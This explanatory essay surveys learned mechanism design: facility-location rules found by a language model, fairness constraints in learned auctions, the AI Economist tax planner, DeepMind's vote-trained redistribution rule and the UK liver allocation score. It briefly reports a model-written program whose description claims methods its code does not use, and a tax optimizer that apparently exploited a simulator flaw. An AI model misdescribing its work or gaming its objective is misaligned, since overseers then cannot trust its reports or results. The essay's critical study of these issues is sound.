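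A planner can also try to avoid writing an objective. Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Learning Neural Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism from Examples*, trained a network on examples of matchings. The network learns to use public information about the participants to set the order in which they choose. Their reported preferences don't affect the order, so participants still can't gain by misreporting them. But if the examples come from past decisions, the network may also learn whatever was unfair about those decisions.

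### Language models that place facilities

Suppose a town wants to build clinics along a road that runs from 0 to 1. Residents report where they would like one, and each wants the nearest clinic to be as close as possible. If the town builds a single clinic, putting it at the median reported location minimizes the total distance and gives no one a reason to lie. If it builds several and places them to minimize the total distance, a resident can sometimes get a closer clinic by lying.

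*Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Thach, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o mini, now an old model, to search for better rules. The model writes each rule as a short Python program with a description. The search keeps the best 16 programs, prompts the model for variations and repeats this for 20 generations. A program's score is the average distance, plus a penalty of 1 if regret exceeds a set tolerance. Lower scores are better, and the average distance can never exceed 1, so a program that exceeds the tolerance can never rank above one that stays within it.

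The table shows the average distance with five residents spread uniformly along the road. Regret, in brackets, is the average gain from lying for the resident who could gain most.

| Facilities | Best fixed-rank rule | RegretNet | Program by language model | Lowest possible if nobody lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2004 | 0.2013 (0.0013) | 0.2004 | 0.2004 |
| 2 | 0.0840 | 0.0850 (0.0029) | 0.0837 | 0.0710 |
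| 3 | 0.0333 | 0.0349 (0.0021) | 0.0332 (0.0002) | 0.0280 |
| 4 | 0.0168 | 0.0200 (0.0016) | 0.0085 (0.0007) | 0.0085 |

The fixed-rank rules are truthful and put facilities at residents in set positions, such as the second and fourth from the left. The programs improve on these rules only slightly, except with four facilities, where the average distance falls by half. That program gives the same average distance as the placement chosen without regard to lying, so the search probably just found that placement. The program passed because Thach and colleagues normally set the tolerance at the regret that remained in RegretNet's training.

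The measured regret is probably too low as well, because the test included only ten random lies per resident. Suppose residents live at 0, 0.30, 0.40, 0.52 and 1, and the rule makes the closest two share a facility at the left one's home. The resident at 0.40 then travels 0.10. By reporting 0.42, they become the left member of a new closest pair and travel only 0.02. Under such a rule, residents would gain about 0.004 on average from their best lies, which is over five times the measured figure and nearly half the average distance.

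Because the programs were readable, Thach and colleagues could find a flaw in one designed for two facilities. According to its description, the program used "clustering and optimization", but the code only split the residents into a left and a right half and took a weighted median of each. No resident could gain by lying when there were five residents, as the program was designed for, but Thach and colleagues used the code to construct a case with six residents and different weights in which one could.

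Those weights set how much each resident's distance counts, and they alone can determine the outcome. In one set of tests, one of five residents had a weight of 5 and the others had 1 each. Because that resident had more than half the total weight, the best place for a single facility was always wherever that resident wanted it. The optimal rule was therefore a dictatorship, which is perfectly truthful.

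### Fairness scores in learned auctions

In an advertising auction, the items for sale are chances to show an ad to particular users. If advertisers bid more to reach men, an auction that maximizes revenue may show a job ad mostly to men. *ProportionNet* (Kuo, Curry and colleagues, 2020) added a fairness requirement to RegretNet to prevent this. For any two similar users, the differences between their chances of seeing each advertiser's ad may add up to no more than a limit d. A limit of 0 requires identical chances, and a limit of 1 left the auction practically unconstrained in the paper's tests. Training penalizes violations with weights that rise over time, as it does for regret.

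| Advertisers × users | Revenue, d = 1 | Revenue, d = 0 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 2 | 0.546 | 0.538 | 1.5% |
| 2 × 2 | 0.865 | 0.830 | 4.0% |
| 3 × 2 | 1.056 | 1.004 | 4.9% |
| 5 × 2 | 1.307 | 1.230 | 5.9% |
| 2 × 6 | 2.665 | 2.591 | 2.8% |

Equal treatment seems to reduce revenue only slightly in these markets, and the true loss may be even smaller. Selling both users as a bundle always gives them the same ad, so it meets the strictest fairness limit exactly. With two advertisers, a truthful auction for the bundle with the best reserve price earns 0.839, more than the network's 0.830. In some larger markets, the networks earned less than separate Myerson auctions even without a fairness limit. In others, they earned much more but had high regret and unfairness. Comparisons between the columns are therefore unreliable for these larger markets.

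Kuo and colleagues also tested biased bidding. Three advertisers bid for four users, two of whom had a relevant qualification. The advertisers valued two of the users more because of an irrelevant trait, such as gender. When the trait raised those users' values by 1, requiring equal treatment of users with the same qualification reduced revenue by only 1 percent.

An auction can satisfy the limit without being fair in the sense people had in mind. Suppose a man sees a job ad with probability 0.05 and a woman with probability 0.01. The difference is 0.04, well within a limit of 0.25, but the man is five times as likely to see the ad. US regulators use a rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of another's, and here the woman's rate is 20 percent of the man's. An auction that shows the ad to nobody would get a perfect score, because the difference would be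 zero. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not match the 80 percent rule, and warn that formulas can put "a veneer of objectivity over highly contested notions of equality and justice".

Peri, Curry and colleagues (2021), in *PreferenceNet*, tried to learn fairness from examples instead. People, or a formula used in their place, compare pairs of allocations. A second network learns from these comparisons to score allocations, and the auction network is trained to raise both that score and revenue. In tests with three known definitions of fairness, this worked about as well as putting the formula directly into the loss. The hardest definition to meet was a quota guaranteeing every bidder a minimum share of each item, especially with many bidders.

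Peri and colleagues also surveyed people. In one survey, 140 participants applied a given definition of fairness, and in another, 345 compared allocations without being given a definition. The researchers report that the method captured these preferences.

However, the auction changes during training and produces allocations that nobody has judged. To save money, the program labels these new examples with its own scoring network, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. The quota also has a loophole, because it measures only how bidders share an item when it sells, not how often it sells. Two advertisers who each get the item 1 percent of the time have equal shares, although 98 percent of the time nobody gets it. The fairness score does not penalize this, though the revenue goal discourages it.

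### Equality times productivity

The AI Economist (Zheng et al., 2022) is a system that designs income taxes. Simulated citizens, who dislike work, gather materials, trade and build houses for money. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket. Both the citizens and the planner learn by trial and error, so citizens can change how they work when taxes change. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains that training both together is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. Training therefore phases in the citizens' dislike of work, then phases in taxes, and exposes citizens to many tax rates early on.

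One of the planner's objectives was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality is 1 minus a rescaled Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The product sounds like an even balance, but it is a weighted sum in disguise. For four people with incomes x₁ to x₄, from lowest to highest, it equals

2x₁ + (4/3)x₂ + (2/3)x₃ + 0·x₄.

The product is a weighted sum of incomes. For any number of people, the weights fall in equal steps from 2 for the poorest to 0 for the richest, so the richest person's income does not count. Incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 score 66.7, and they would still score 66.7 if the 40 became 100. The product also ignores effort, so a tax that makes people work much longer for slightly more money can raise the score while making them worse off.

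In a simple one-step economy, the learned taxes matched the optimal taxes given by economist Emmanuel Saez's formula. In a richer simulation with four citizens, they beat a version of that formula by 12 percent on equality times productivity, and by 8 percent on a second objective, total welfare with more weight on the poor. The highest marginal rates fell on middle incomes. Skilled citizens also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods.

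Rawat calls the result suggestive rather than decisive, because the ranking depends on the chosen objective and citizens can respond only in ways the simulation allows. Real people could, for example, emigrate or vote against the planner.

Later simulations are much larger. In 2024, Mi and colleagues built one with up to 10,000 households, based on US data, and again saw households learn to avoid taxes. In 2025 they reported a tax policy that raised output per person to four times the level under the Saez formula and 19 times the level under the 2022 US federal schedule. No tax reform could plausibly make the US economy 19 times larger, so the optimizer probably found a weakness in the simulator.

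Another approach leaves the choice of weights until after training. Rawat, Biswas and colleagues (2025) studied climate policy with two goals, low temperature and high economic output. They trained 100 policies with different weights and kept those that no other policy beat on both goals. People can then choose between actual results, as a purchasing team does in scenario navigation.

### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

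Koster and colleagues at DeepMind let people's votes define the objective. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), groups of four played an investment game for money. One player started each round with 10 coins, and the other three started with the same number or fewer. Players could put coins into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent, and a rule then divided the fund among them. After playing under two rules, they voted for the one they preferred.

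Suppose three players have 2 coins each and contribute everything, while the rich player contributes 5 of their 10. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins. The table shows players' final holdings, including coins they kept, under the study's three standard rules.

| How the rule divides the fund | Rich player | Each poor player |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 13.0 | 3.2 |
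| In proportion to the share of their own coins that players contributed | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers trained networks to imitate how people had played and voted, then trained a redistribution rule to win votes from these simulated players. The learned rule resembled the last rule in the table, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. A majority of real players preferred it to each of the three standard rules.

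This objective needs no formula for fairness, but it depends on who votes. Under the last rule in the table, three players do better than under any other rule, while the rich player ends up with less than their initial 10 coins. If three players had 10 coins and one had 2, and they contributed the same shares as before, the three rich players would do best under the second rule and could outvote the poor one. Koster and colleagues discuss this risk of a tyranny of the majority and present their method as a research tool, not as a way to let AI govern.

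The simulated players are another weak point. Rawat cites Tacchetti, a co-author of the study, and colleagues, who warn that models trained to imitate people may fail when people know they are being modeled and act strategically. Players in the experiment had little time to learn how to exploit the rule, while citizens living under a tax system would have years.

In a follow-up published in 2025, Koster and colleagues trained a rule for sharing a resource that runs out if too few people give something back. The objective was the players' total return instead of votes. The learned rule was generous when the resource was plentiful and temporarily gave less to people who had not contributed. After studying it, the researchers wrote a similar rule that they could explain to players. Players preferred the explainable rule, so total return had evidently left out something that mattered to them.

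The method of counting votes can also change the winner. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by three votes to two. But under the Borda count, which gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, B wins by 7 points to 6. An and Du cite findings that the usual way of training language models on people's preferences amounts to a Borda count, even when the developers did not mean to choose a voting rule.

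### Who is offered the next liver

In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, began using a national score to decide which adults on the ordinary waiting list are offered livers from brain-dead donors. People chose what the score should measure, and statisticians fitted survival models to data on past patients. No optimizer searched for the allocation rule, so the score is not a trained mechanism, but it still ranks patients by a written objective, which can be misspecified.

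For every available liver, a computer uses 21 facts about each patient and 7 about the donor to predict how long the patient would live with and without the transplant. It counts survival only up to five years. The difference between the two predictions is the transplant benefit score, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer.

The five-year limit can reverse the ranking of two patients. Suppose a younger patient would live 2.5 years without a transplant and 25 years with one, while an older patient would live 0.5 years without one and 12 years with one. The younger patient would gain 22.5 years and the older one 11.5. If only the first five years are counted, the gains become 2.5 and 4.5 years, and the older patient gets the liver.

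In a 2024 modeling study, *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia and colleagues applied the score to 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit, filling in some of the data with synthetic values. The two age groups were equally ill by standard measures.

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
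| Survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

Both groups' predicted survival after a transplant is close to the five-year limit (1,826 days), so it hardly affects the ranking. Nearly all of the difference comes from how soon patients would die without a transplant, so the score mostly measures urgency, although it was intended to measure benefit.

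NHS Blood and Transplant defends the scheme on the grounds that fewer patients now die while waiting. Attia and colleagues acknowledge that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and that death rates became more equal across ages. If younger patients can wait longer, offering the liver to someone who can't may save a life. But a younger patient may become much sicker while waiting, and the score doesn't count the decades of life that a transplant could add.

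In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia and colleagues reported that the score could predict longer survival without a transplant for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without cancer, which lowered the cancer patient's priority. One likely reason is that doctors put cancer patients on the list while their livers still work fairly well, so cancer looks less dangerous in the past data than it is.

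Better data and models could correct the cancer predictions, but they would not remove the five-year limit, which is part of the objective. A ten-year limit would count more of what younger patients gain, but the predictions would have to be based on people who had transplants at least ten years ago, when treatment was different.
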